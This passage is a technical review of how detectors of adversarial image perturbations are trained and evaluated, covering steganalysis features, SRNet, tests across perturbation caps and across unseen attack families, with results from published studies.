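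The researchers hadn't tuned the detector's design, and they noted that other settings might succeed at 400 directly. In that case, the difficulty would still be a training problem. But the detector scored 78%, so 22% of its answers were wrong, and nobody knows how many of those errors better training could remove. The experiment shows that perturbations of this size are detectable in principle, but not that they are easy to detect well.

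### The re-test with minimum-distortion images

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three of the 2017 designs and first tested them against an attacker unaware of the detector, using images from the L2 version of the C&W attack. When trained on such images from MNIST, the two designs that read pixels caught almost all new adversarial digits, with 98.5% for Grosse and colleagues' extra class and 98% for Gong and colleagues' separate network.

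On CIFAR-10, the same two designs reached a 70% detection rate only with a 40% false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner consider this a failure even before an attacker tries to evade the detector. The inventors of these designs had not claimed that they would resist this attack on CIFAR-10. Metzen and colleagues' detector, which reads an inner layer, caught 81% of this attack's images with a 28% false positive rate. The same kind of detector caught 99% of the images from two simpler attacks, FGSM and JSMA.

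The difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 is less surprising when the perturbations are measured on the same scale. The smallest perturbations that fooled the classifier had an average L2 size of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 19 grey levels per value on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool. In the toy model, the sum of squares would detect about a quarter of perturbations as small as those on CIFAR-10.

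The signal was certainly weak, but training difficulty also seems to have played a part. Carlini and Wagner found Metzen and colleagues' detector "very difficult and highly sensitive" to train, and tried different optimisers, settings and starting weights to get it to work. They report the best detector they managed to train, so the 81% doesn't establish an upper limit.

The detector's position may also have reduced its score in the re-test. Carlini and Wagner attached it after the classifier's first group of layers, but Harder and colleagues found that minimum-distortion attacks such as DeepFool and C&W are easier to detect from later layers.

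### What steganalysis offers

Steganography hides a message in an image by making tiny changes to its pixels, often of only one grey level, and steganalysis tries to detect whether a message is present. Steganalysts have therefore spent years on almost the same problem as detecting small adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared adversarial examples to "accidental steganography", and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, tested how well the comparison holds.

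The detectors used two standard sets of hand-designed features, both computed from residuals, or prediction errors. SPAM has 686 features, which describe how the difference between two neighbouring pixels predicts the next differences along the same line. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) has 34,671 features. It predicts each pixel in 45 different ways and counts how often different residuals occur side by side. An ensemble of simple linear classifiers then learns to separate clean images from adversarial ones.

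Liu and colleagues attacked a VGG16 on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and used 25,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing. They tested each detector on the same attack it was trained on. The table gives the average of the accuracies on clean and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows results for an earlier detector that uses the classifier's late layers.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Late layers |
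|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cap of 8 grey levels | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| FGSM, cap of 2 | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Iterated FGSM, cap of 8 | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| Iterated FGSM, cap of 2 | 94% | 97% | 79% |
| DeepFool | 85% | 95% | 59% |
| C&W | 69% | 90% | 53% |

SRM lost only a point or so when the cap fell from 8 to 2, and it still worked against both minimum-distortion attacks. But on CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues' image-based detector did little better than guessing on DeepFool and C&W. Image size probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't perform very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the images are too small, and the toy model also predicts a large advantage for bigger images. The detectors differ too, and SRM describes the relations between neighbouring pixels in far more detail.

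Liu and colleagues also gave the detector partial knowledge of the pattern. They attacked each incoming image, aiming at up to 100 random labels, and recorded which pixels these attacks would change most. The detector then gave more weight to features from those pixels. On C&W images, this raised SPAM's average accuracy from 69% to 82% and SRM's from 90% to 93%. The method estimates where a perturbation is likely to be, but not its signs, so the detector is still far from a matched filter. Still, this improvement is what we would expect if the pattern is the main source of information.

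#### Networks that keep the fine detail

Deep networks have since overtaken hand-designed features in steganalysis, but only after some changes to the usual architecture. An ordinary image classifier soon shrinks its feature maps by pooling, which replaces each small block of numbers with their average or maximum. This helps it recognise a truck, because the exact position of an edge doesn't matter, but makes it harder to find a faint, noise-like signal. If neighbouring values change by +1 and −1, for example, their average stays the same. *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (2024) explains that pooling acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and that leaving it out preserves the hidden signal.

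In the toy model, suppose every value moves by one grey level in a random direction, and the detector averages the residuals in blocks of two by two before squaring them. Averaging reduces the noise as well as the perturbation, but it leaves a quarter as many values to add up, so the detection rate falls from 47% to about 20%. The drop can be smaller for a trained network, because it can record fine patterns in extra feature maps before it pools them.

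Chaumont (*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, 2019) advises against shrinking the feature maps in the first blocks, and notes that most steganalysis networks use average rather than maximum pooling because the hidden signal is so weak. SRNet, introduced in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), keeps the full resolution of the image through its first seven blocks and learns its own filters for computing residuals. Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet detector, by contrast, took as input the classifier's features after four rounds of maximum pooling. This may have made weak perturbations harder to learn, although their 78% result shows that pooling hadn't destroyed the signal.

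SRNet needs more training data because it learns its filters rather than starting with fixed ones. Chaumont says that it needs more than 15,000 pairs of clean and altered images and careful initialisation. Fixed filters suppress the picture's content and leave the fine detail. Networks that start with them converge faster, and the filters are probably necessary when there are only about 4,000 pairs. Even with the larger sets, accuracy kept improving as researchers added images.

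#### Starting with a strong signal

Steganalysts, who detect messages hidden in images, know this training problem well. They measure a message's payload in bits per pixel (bpp), and a lower payload changes fewer pixels. *Steganalysis via a Convolutional Neural Network using Large Convolution Filters* (2016) found that training converged more slowly at 0.1 bpp than at 0.4 bpp. Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021) write in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* that detectors trained on low payloads are well known to perform worse and sometimes fail to converge.

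The usual remedy is curriculum learning, which starts with an easy version of the task and moves to a harder one. Singh and colleagues first trained their network at a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel (bpp), then continued from those weights at 0.3 bpp for 200 more passes, with a learning rate that started at a ten-thousandth of the original. *CIS-Net* (2019) did the same from 0.5 to 0.4 bpp and suggests that this works because the features learnt on strong signals guide the search for the places where weak ones are hidden. The split between training and test images has to stay the same at every stage.

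Metzen and colleagues' case looks like the same problem. A detector trained from scratch at 400 couldn't learn the pattern, but one trained at 1,200 could partly recognise it at 400. Continuing to train the 1,200 detector on the weaker images might bring the score well above 78%, but they don't report trying this. Curriculum learning doesn't always work for the weakest signals, though. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for Image Steganalysis with Shared Normalization* (2017) used it and still found networks ineffective at low payloads.

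#### A steganalysis network on adversarial images

Bonnet and colleagues trained SRNet to detect adversarial images. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier than VGG16, on 224×224 ImageNet photographs. They trained the detector on 15,651 pairs of clean and FGSM images, mirroring and rotating some of the pairs. For each image, they raised the FGSM distortion only until EfficientNet-b0's label changed. Every image in the test had integer pixel values. The table gives the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%. PGD is in its L2 form, and DDN is another attack that looks for a small L2 perturbation.

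| Attack | Average L2 size | SRM | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72% | 83% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 84 | 65% | 81% | 93.3% |
| C&W | 97 | 69% | 84% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 186 | 80% | 92% | 94.8% |

These perturbations are much smaller than the one Metzen and colleagues' detector could not learn to detect. An L2 size of 84 is about 0.2 of a grey level per value. Since the smallest change is one whole level, a perturbation of that size can alter at most 7,056 of the 150,528 values, or less than 5%. SRNet still detected 93% of the PGD images, after training on FGSM images whose distortion was more than three times as large.

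SRNet's results hardly varied between L2 sizes of 84 and 286, so size was evidently a poor guide to how detectable an attack was. In the toy model, with its noise of 5 grey levels, the sum of squares would catch only about 13% of perturbations of size 84. That would suggest SRNet had learnt a pattern, but the figure is sensitive to the noise level and would be 94% with noise of 2 grey levels. A network may get some of the benefit of lower noise by concentrating on the smooth parts of a photograph, such as a clear sky. In the model that Bonnet and colleagues describe, a change counts in proportion to its square divided by the local noise variance, so a change of one grey level counts 25 times as much in an area with noise of 1 as in an area with noise of 5.

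SRM did clearly worse here than in Liu and colleagues' tests. Bonnet and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the earlier results, and suggest that the cause was either their finer attacks or rounding to whole values. They also applied SRM to brightness alone, and the colour version was 11 to 16 points better. The choice of detector seems to matter a great deal at the smallest perturbation sizes, since detection rates on the same PGD images ran from 65% to 93%.

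### Recent results at caps of one to four grey levels

Small perturbation caps have remained harder for most detectors. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) tested several versions of its detectors against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On one dataset, the detectors missed between 1% and 17% of the adversarial images at a cap of 4/255, and between 20% and 37% at 1/255. The attack's success rate also fell, from 99.9% at the larger cap to 74% at the smaller one. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested the detector EPS-AD on attacks it hadn't seen. Its average AUC was 94% at caps of 8 and 16 grey levels, and "notably lower" at 4.

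*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) obtained much better results at a cap of 3/255. Its detector protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class names. It uses features that CLIP already computes and leaves CLIP's weights frozen. Three small networks, trained on 8,000 clean images and copies of them perturbed with PGD, each score the image. The detector flags the image only if the average score is high and a separate linear classifier also labels it adversarial. On 224×224 ImageNet photographs, it caught between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks in five settings of PGD and AutoAttack-type methods. It wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images (0.027%).

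The signal was evidently strong in CLIP's features. The detector missed one of the 3,066 successful attacks from a 40-step PGD when trained on 8,000 pairs, and about 10 when trained on only 256. But most other methods did not find this signal. Seven other detectors caught between 14% and 96% of the same attacks, with thresholds set for the same target of one false alarm per 1,000 clean images. Most of the seven were not trained on adversarial images.

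VoteAlign's cap of 3/255 is small by the usual standard, but the perturbations may not be small compared with what the attack needs to change the label. A change of three grey levels in every value of a 224×224 image has an L2 size of 1,164. That is close to the 1,200 at which Metzen and colleagues' detector learnt without trouble, and more than ten times the average for Bonnet and colleagues' PGD images. PGD also keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so it may move CLIP's inner features much further than necessary. Wan and Yang's comparison includes neither DeepFool nor C&W, and all their attacks targeted the classifier alone. Their results show that a trained detector can work very well at 3/255 on large images, but not how it would do at 1/255 or against an attacker who stops as soon as the label changes.

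Some detection signals do not weaken as the perturbation cap shrinks. *A Few Large Shifts* combines two scores from the classifier's inner layers, and on CIFAR-10 one generally improved as the cap rose from 0.01 to 0.1 while the other often got worse. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the fact that a small perturbation can't move an image far past a decision boundary. A detector can therefore flag every image close to a boundary, and the smaller the cap, the fewer clean images it flags by mistake. On MNIST, the paper's two detectors caught every adversarial image, with a false positive rate below 3% for L2 caps up to 0.2, about 17% at a cap of 1 and 80% at 3. On ImageNet they caught at least 98.8%, but the false positive rate at a cap of 1 was below 55%, which is still far too high for most uses.

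## Choosing the caps to train on and testing at others

A builder must choose the perturbation caps for the training images without knowing which cap an attacker will use. To measure how that choice affects detection, they can train a detector at each of several caps and test every detector at all of them.

### Running a cap-by-cap test

Suppose the caps are 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. The builder attacks the training images at each cap and trains one detector per cap, then attacks the test images at the same four caps and runs every detector on all four test sets. The true positive rates fill a grid with a row for each training cap and a column for each test cap. Each row also needs a single false positive rate, because clean images have no cap.

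Each cap must allow the same size of perturbation throughout, so if a network rescales its inputs, the builder should convert the cap and the step size to match, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do. The builder should score every detector on the same set of successful attacks, as Wan and Yang do. Fewer attacks succeed at small caps, which leaves fewer images to test on, so the grid should also include the attack's success rate at each cap.

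Comparing a low rate with the others in its column helps explain it. If a detector trained at 8 misses most images at 1 but a detector trained at 1 catches them, a smaller training cap will help. If both miss them, either the signal is too weak or training didn't find it.

Some recent papers, including both of these, still test at a single cap, but *USAD* (2026), which tests images in batches, gives results for several.

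### A collapse that an average would hide

Gong and colleagues tested one row of such a grid on CIFAR-10, training a detector on FGSM images with a cap of 0.03 and testing it at four caps. The grey levels in the table assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Test cap | Grey levels | Clean images passed | Adversarial images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 76 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 0.1 | about 25 | 99.96% | 100% |
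| 0.03 | about 8 | 99.96% | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | about 2.5 | 99.96% | 0.30% |

The detector catches almost every adversarial image at three of the caps but almost none at 0.01, so an attacker who chooses that cap gets nearly everything through. Averaging the four detection rates gives 75%, which obscures this failure. The average also depends on which caps the experimenter includes. It is 99.99% without 0.01, and 50% with only 0.01 and 0.03. Accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the failure either, since it is the same in every test.

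Gong and colleagues found similar results on MNIST and SVHN. They didn't report the classifier's accuracy at each cap, so it is unclear how many of the images at 0.01 it misclassified. They also didn't report a detector trained at 0.01, which might have caught those images.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, trained six detectors at a cap of 2 grey levels, tested them at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and reported averages over caps. On SVHN, the detector based on steganalysis features was right 81.0% of the time at 2, about 95% at 4 and 8, and only 58% at 1, not far above guessing. Its average over the three unfamiliar caps was 82.8%, slightly higher than its accuracy at the training cap, so the average alone doesn't show how poorly it did at 1.

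### Grids with more than one row

Metzen and colleagues tested every combination of training and test caps. On CIFAR-10, the caps were 1 to 4 grey levels for the L∞ attacks and 20 to 80 for the L2 attack. Detectors trained at small caps worked reasonably well at larger ones, but those trained at large caps did not generalise well to small ones. Results were roughly the same on ImageNet, with L∞ caps of 2, 4 and 6 and L2 caps of 400, 800 and 1,200. The exception was the L2 attack at 400, where training at that cap had failed and the detector trained at 1,200 did better.

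Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, built similar grids for detectors attached to an inner layer of each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used five versions of PGD, from weak to strong. The detector trained on the weakest version had an AUC of 100% against all five. The table shows how well detectors trained on each version detected the weakest one.

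| PGD version used for training | AUC with VGG19 | AUC with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, cap 0.125 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 steps, cap 0.125 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 100 steps, cap 0.125 | 90.1% | 99.6% |
| 40 larger steps, cap 8 | 74.3% | 50% |
| 200 larger steps, cap 8 | 61.8% | 50% |

The first three versions have the same cap, yet the AUC on VGG19 fell by ten points. Seven steps of 0.007 can move a value at most 0.049 from its starting point, while 100 steps can take it to the edge of the cap. A grid should therefore include the number and size of the steps as well as ε.

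Sterneck and colleagues don't state their pixel scale, and their caps are odd on both of the usual scales. On a 0-to-1 scale, a cap of 8 allows any change. On a 0-to-255 scale, a cap of 0.125 is smaller than the smallest change an image file can store. Their grids are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size at realistic caps.

### Why detectors generalise upwards

Training places a boundary between the scores of clean and adversarial images. If the score rises with the size of the perturbation, training at a large cap leaves a wide gap and the boundary settles somewhere in the middle, so images with small perturbations fall on the clean side. Training at a small cap puts the boundary close to the clean images, and images with larger perturbations score further above it. Sterneck and colleagues give much the same explanation for what they call "one-way transferability".

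Gong and colleagues' error rates fit this account. At a cap of 0.03, the detector wrongly flagged 4 clean images in 10,000 and missed 3 adversarial ones, as one would expect if the boundary lay about midway between the two groups. An attack at 0.01 changes images only a third as much, so they stay on the clean side of the boundary.

Moving the threshold sometimes fixes this. Sterneck and colleagues trained one detector on strong FGSM images and tested it on weak PGD ones. Its AUC was 99.9%, but its accuracy was 50.4% because nearly every score was below the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, the accuracy would have been over 99%. No threshold would have helped the ResNet18 detectors with an AUC of 50%.

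Gong and colleagues' detector was probably somewhere in between. At a cap of 0.01, it flagged 30 of 10,000 adversarial images and 4 of 10,000 clean ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, these rates imply an AUC of about 67%, and a threshold that allowed 5% false positives would catch about 15% of the attacks. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few dozen images in the tails of the curves.

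Gong and colleagues' own explanation is that the adversarial images made with a small ε are a "superset" of those made with a larger one, which would mean that a detector trained at a small cap has already seen the large-cap images. Taken literally, this is wrong. FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so an image made at 0.03 is not in the set made at 0.01. If each set instead includes every image its cap allows, the larger cap's set contains the smaller one's.

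FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, so it changes the image in the same direction whatever the cap on perturbation size. Its adversarial versions of one photograph therefore lie on a straight line until pixel values reach black or white. If the detector's score keeps rising along that line, a detector that catches the image at a cap of 0.01 will also catch it at 0.03. This argument fails for detectors whose scores don't keep rising.

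Peng and colleagues report some of these results. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four of the six detectors they tested, all trained at a cap of 2. Their own method, AED-PADA, trains on several attacks chosen to be unlike each other. LID compares an image's inner features with those of its neighbours, and SID looks for images that respond unusually to shifts in the decision boundary.

| Detector | Cap 1 | Cap 2 | Cap 4 | Cap 8 |
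|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED-PADA | 89.9% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| Steganalysis features | 67.8% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| LID | 56.2% | 84.4% | 71.0% | 76.1% |
| SID | 55.2% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 64.6% |

All six detectors did worse at 1 than at 2, but LID and SID also did worse at 4 and 8. SID may do worse at these larger caps because a larger perturbation moves the image well past the decision boundary, where it behaves more like a clean image of the wrong class. The test images came from seven attacks that the detectors had not trained on, so even the column for 2 is not a fully matched test. Still, the results are a reason to test at large caps as well as small ones.

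### Which caps to train on

The simplest remedy is to train at the smallest cap at which the attack still fools the classifier. Metzen and colleagues chose caps in a similar way when they compared layers, and Sterneck and colleagues recommend training on weaker attacks.

The main cost is more false positives, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* makes it possible to estimate how many. It reports the share of attacks missed and the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number. If the test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the false positive rate is

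$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{F_1} - \text{TPR} - 1$$

The table applies this to its results for a logistic regression with access to the classifier's internals, on CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack.

| Cap | Attacks that fool the classifier | Attacks missed by the detector | Estimated false positive rate | Attacks that fool the classifier and escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
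| 8/255 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 30% | 31% | 17% |

As the cap shrinks, the detector misses more attacks and flags more clean images. If the builder held the false positive rate at 2% at every cap, the detector would miss much more than 30% of attacks at 1/255. Training can also fail outright at a small cap, as it did for Metzen and colleagues at 400.

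#### Mixing caps

Training at mixed caps comes from work on making classifiers robust. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that a network trained at a fixed cap (ε) became robust only to that cap. They therefore drew a new cap for each adversarial training image from half of a bell curve that peaks at zero and stops at 16 grey levels, so about half the values were below 5. Under a one-step attack on ImageNet, the resulting classifier got 73.5% to 74.5% of images right at every cap from 2 to 16, compared with 27% to 31% for an ordinary classifier. It lost 0.8 points of accuracy on clean images. The method gave little protection against iterated attacks.

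A detector's builder shouldn't copy this distribution unchanged. About 5% of the draws are below half a grey level, and an FGSM image made with such a small ε is identical to the clean one after rounding to whole grey levels. This doesn't harm a classifier, because the image's class label is still correct. But a detector would see the same image labelled both clean and adversarial, which pushes it towards false positives. The detector's training range should start at the smallest cap that still fools the classifier.

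A detector trained on a mix of caps will probably have fewer false positives than one trained only at that smallest cap, but miss more of the weakest attacks. Those attacks make up only part of its training set, so it can reach a low loss while missing many of them. Training should also be more stable, because every batch contains some strong perturbations. These are predictions, because Kurakin and colleagues worked only on classifiers, and Gong and colleagues discuss mixing but don't report a mixed-cap detector.

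*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes another way to get a range of caps. For each image, the attack starts at a minimum ε and multiplies it by a fixed factor until the classifier makes a mistake or ε reaches a maximum. The aim was to avoid a "robustness cliff", where a classifier trained at one ε fails against an attacker with a slightly larger one. A detector's performance instead drops sharply below its training cap, but the same procedure suits it because each image gets roughly the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

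#### Starting large and shrinking

The curriculum method from steganalysis is mainly useful when training at a small cap fails, and it requires an extra round of training for each reduction in the cap. It doesn't reduce false positives, because the boundary ends up about as close to the clean images as it would if training directly at the small cap had succeeded. A builder could combine the methods by starting at a cap where training works, gradually adding smaller caps, and stopping when the false positive rate becomes unacceptable.

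### Whether attackers need small perturbations

Training and testing at different caps is worthwhile only if attackers use small perturbations. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that an adversarial example need not be a small change to a clean image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly argues that what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. If nobody looks at the images, an attacker has no obvious reason to keep the changes invisible.

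Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that a detector gives attackers a reason to limit the perturbation, because a larger one, though more likely to fool the classifier, is also easier for a machine to notice. They measured how often C&W images both fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier and escaped their own detector, which looks for inner-layer activity that is unusual for every class. This rate peaked at about 13% at a moderate attack strength and fell at higher strengths.

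Miller and colleagues were arguing against *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey that calls it a misconception that "adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed". According to the survey, an attacker who may change an image by a given amount will use that change to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label. Miller and colleagues object that this helps the attacker only if the detector does nothing more than flag low-confidence predictions.

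But *Wild Patterns* also describes a detector that worked against small perturbations and failed against larger ones. It protected the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, by rejecting images whose inner features were far from those of the training images. Larger perturbations made the features of a laundry detergent indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the picture still looked nothing like a cup. So whether a stronger attack is easier to detect depends on what the detector measures.

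Neither of these two detectors was trained on adversarial images. For trained detectors, the AutoAttack results above support Miller and colleagues. At 1/255 the attack fooled the classifier little more than half the time, but 17% of attempts both succeeded and escaped detection, compared with 2% at 8/255. An attacker who suspects that there is a detector would therefore do better with the smaller cap, even without knowing how the detector works. A builder who tests only at 8/255 could miss the most successful attacks.

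## Testing on attacks the detector has not seen

A defender has to choose which attacks to train the detector on before the attacker chooses which one to use. Even an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists may get past it, for example by using DeepFool when the detector was trained on FGSM. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) makes much the same objection as Meng and Chen did in 2017, that such training assumes the defender knows the attack.

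In experiments on attacks the detector was not trained on, results range from no better than guessing to nearly perfect. Much of the spread comes from which attacks the experimenters chose to test on.

### Building a train-by-test matrix

The test uses a grid like the cap-by-cap one, with attacks in place of caps. Each row is a training attack and each column is a test attack. The diagonal cells hold results for the attack the detector was trained on, and all other cells hold results for attacks it has not seen.

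Nobody can tune the detector's threshold on images from an attack that hasn't appeared yet. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets it on clean images alone, aiming for a false positive rate of 2%. It also tests a change of attack separately from a change of dataset. If both changed at once and the detector failed, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

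Metzen and colleagues published a matrix of accuracies for their ten ImageNet classes.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM, L∞ | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| BIM, L∞ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| BIM, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

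The detector trained on FGSM is 89% accurate on FGSM, 66% on the L2 version of BIM and 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool. At 61% accuracy, it misses most of the DeepFool images. Half of the test images are clean, so accuracy is the average of the share of clean images the detector passes and the share of adversarial images it catches. On FGSM the two shares add up to 178%, so it passes at least 78% of clean images. Its false positive rate is the same for every attack, and on L2 DeepFool the shares add up to 122%, so it catches at most 44% of those adversarial images. If it wrongly flags 11% of clean images, it catches 33%.

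L2 DeepFool images aren't undetectable, since the detector trained on them scores 85%. Training on FGSM simply doesn't teach a detector to find them.

Perturbation size can't explain all the gaps either. The L∞ version of BIM was capped at 2 grey levels and the L2 version at 800, which on a 224×224 image also allows about two grey levels per value. Yet the detectors trained on these two versions scored only 74% and 61% on each other's images. The L∞ version uses only the sign of the gradient and changes most values by similar amounts, while the L2 version changes each value in proportion to its gradient, which concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive.

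Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. Detectors trained on either form of DeepFool scored at least 81% on every attack in the matrix. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did not generalise well to other attacks, while those trained on BIM did relatively well on DeepFool. Detectors trained on the L∞ or L2 version of an attack also transferred well to the other version on CIFAR-10.

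The best attack to train on for one dataset was a poor choice for the other. The choice of layer may explain part of this reversal, since the DeepFool detectors were attached to a different layer from the other detectors on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Metzen and colleagues also limited DeepFool to 6 grey levels on ImageNet.

### What a detector learns from one attack

Any feature that separates clean images from adversarial ones lowers the training loss equally, so the detector tends to learn an easy one. FGSM leaves a fine, even texture over the whole picture, while JSMA drastically changes a few pixels. A detector that relies on either of these features will miss images made by the other attack.

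Gong and colleagues trained detectors on either FGSM or JSMA images. Each detector was right over 99% of the time on the attack it was trained on, but did poorly on the other. Detectors trained on FGSM and on its targeted variant did work on each other's images. Gong and colleagues compare FGSM and JSMA images to two different datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where nobody would expect a classifier trained on one to work on the other.

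Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, also found that detectors trained on FGSM did poorly on JSMA, and vice versa, on CIFAR-10. They used a different kind of detector, which receives both the image and a saliency map showing how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. The failure between FGSM and JSMA was less clear on MNIST. Detectors trained on iterated attacks worked well on both FGSM and JSMA, but detectors trained on FGSM or JSMA worked less well on iterated attacks.

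Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations*, separated the effect of the attack from that of the protected classifier. Their first network estimates the perturbation in an image, and a second network classifies that estimate as adversarial or not. They trained this detector on CIFAR-10 with one attack against one classifier, then tested it on three attacks against three classifiers. The table gives the range of accuracies over all combinations of classifiers.

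| Trained on | PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93–100% | 92–100% | 51–55% |
| C&W | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepFool | 50% | 50% | 89–90% |

Changing the protected classifier made almost no difference, but changing the attack often ruined the detector. The C&W detectors made practically no mistakes on clean images, so an accuracy of 50% means that they missed practically every PGD and DeepFool image. Dong and colleagues also trained a version that names the attack behind an image, and they report that it too works across classifiers. The trace that these detectors use evidently belongs to the algorithm more than to the network under attack. (Two rows of their full table are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, but the pattern doesn't depend on either row.)

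These results don't fit the rule that detectors trained on strong attacks also detect weak ones. C&W and DeepFool are usually harder to detect than PGD, yet training on them was useless against PGD. Dong and colleagues suggest that PGD's perturbations are less complex than those of C&W, so a detector trained on C&W classifies them as clean. Metzen and colleagues' more general explanation seems safer. They argue that transfer depends on whether different attacks select among the many possible perturbations in a consistent way. This could explain the results, since two strong attacks can select quite different perturbations.

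### Holding out whole families

A detector can easily do well on a matrix of attacks that are near copies of each other. BIM and PGD, for example, differ mainly in PGD's random starting point, so PGD is effectively not a new attack for a detector trained on BIM. The test is harder if experimenters group attacks according to what determines the form of their perturbations and leave one whole group out of training at a time.

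| Family | Examples | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Steps along the gradient's sign | FGSM, BIM, PGD | Small changes to most values |
| Smallest sufficient change | DeepFool, C&W | Faint change that just crosses a boundary |
| Few pixels | JSMA, one-pixel attack | Large, isolated changes |
| Queries without gradients | Square Attack, HopSkipJump | Depends on the search method |
| Geometric | Rotation, small local shifts | Pixels move, with no added pattern |

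With these five families, the experimenter would train five detectors, each on four families, and test each on the fifth. The experimenter must also not use the omitted family for any other decision, such as the choice of layer, training length or threshold. Metzen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detectors would break this rule if DeepFool were the omitted attack, because the researchers chose the layer for DeepFool after seeing which one worked best.

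The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of judgment. Metzen and colleagues' results would justify separating L∞ from L2 attacks on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) use a small artificial example to show that changing only the loss within a single algorithm can produce an attack new to the detector.

In one experiment, researchers drew 600 points in a plane from two overlapping clouds, trained a simple classifier to separate them, and attacked it with two versions of PGD. One version maximised the usual cross-entropy loss, which pushed points across the boundary into the other class. The other maximised Gini impurity, a measure of how undecided the classifier is, which pushed points towards the boundary. The researchers limited the perturbation size so that each version cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%. A detector trained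 on the cross-entropy points was right 71% of the time on that version and 62% on the Gini version. A detector trained on the Gini points was right 87% of the time on the Gini version and 63% on the cross-entropy version.

Some recent work includes attacks that differ more from those used in training. *FeatureLens* uses FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs, although FGSM and PGD are an easy pairing. Ben Hmida and Khan trained on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, then swapped the two groups. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* includes a flow-based attack, which shifts pixels instead of adding a pattern. It reports that its detector keeps "substantial performance" on attacks absent from training.

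### Training on a mixture of attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on several attacks at once. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on a mix of FGSM and JSMA images, and it was over 99% accurate on both. The two attacks leave such different traces that a network can apparently learn both without confusion.

A detector trained on several attacks can do worse on each one than a detector trained on that attack alone. In Granese and colleagues' artificial example, a detector trained on both versions of PGD scored 79.8% on the Gini points and 66.3% on the cross-entropy points. It beat each single-attack detector on the version that detector hadn't seen, but scored five to seven percentage points lower on the version that detector was trained on. Each point had only two coordinates, which left the detector little room to separate the traces of the two attacks. Images have many more coordinates,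 but the problem could return as the number of attacks grows or the perturbations shrink.

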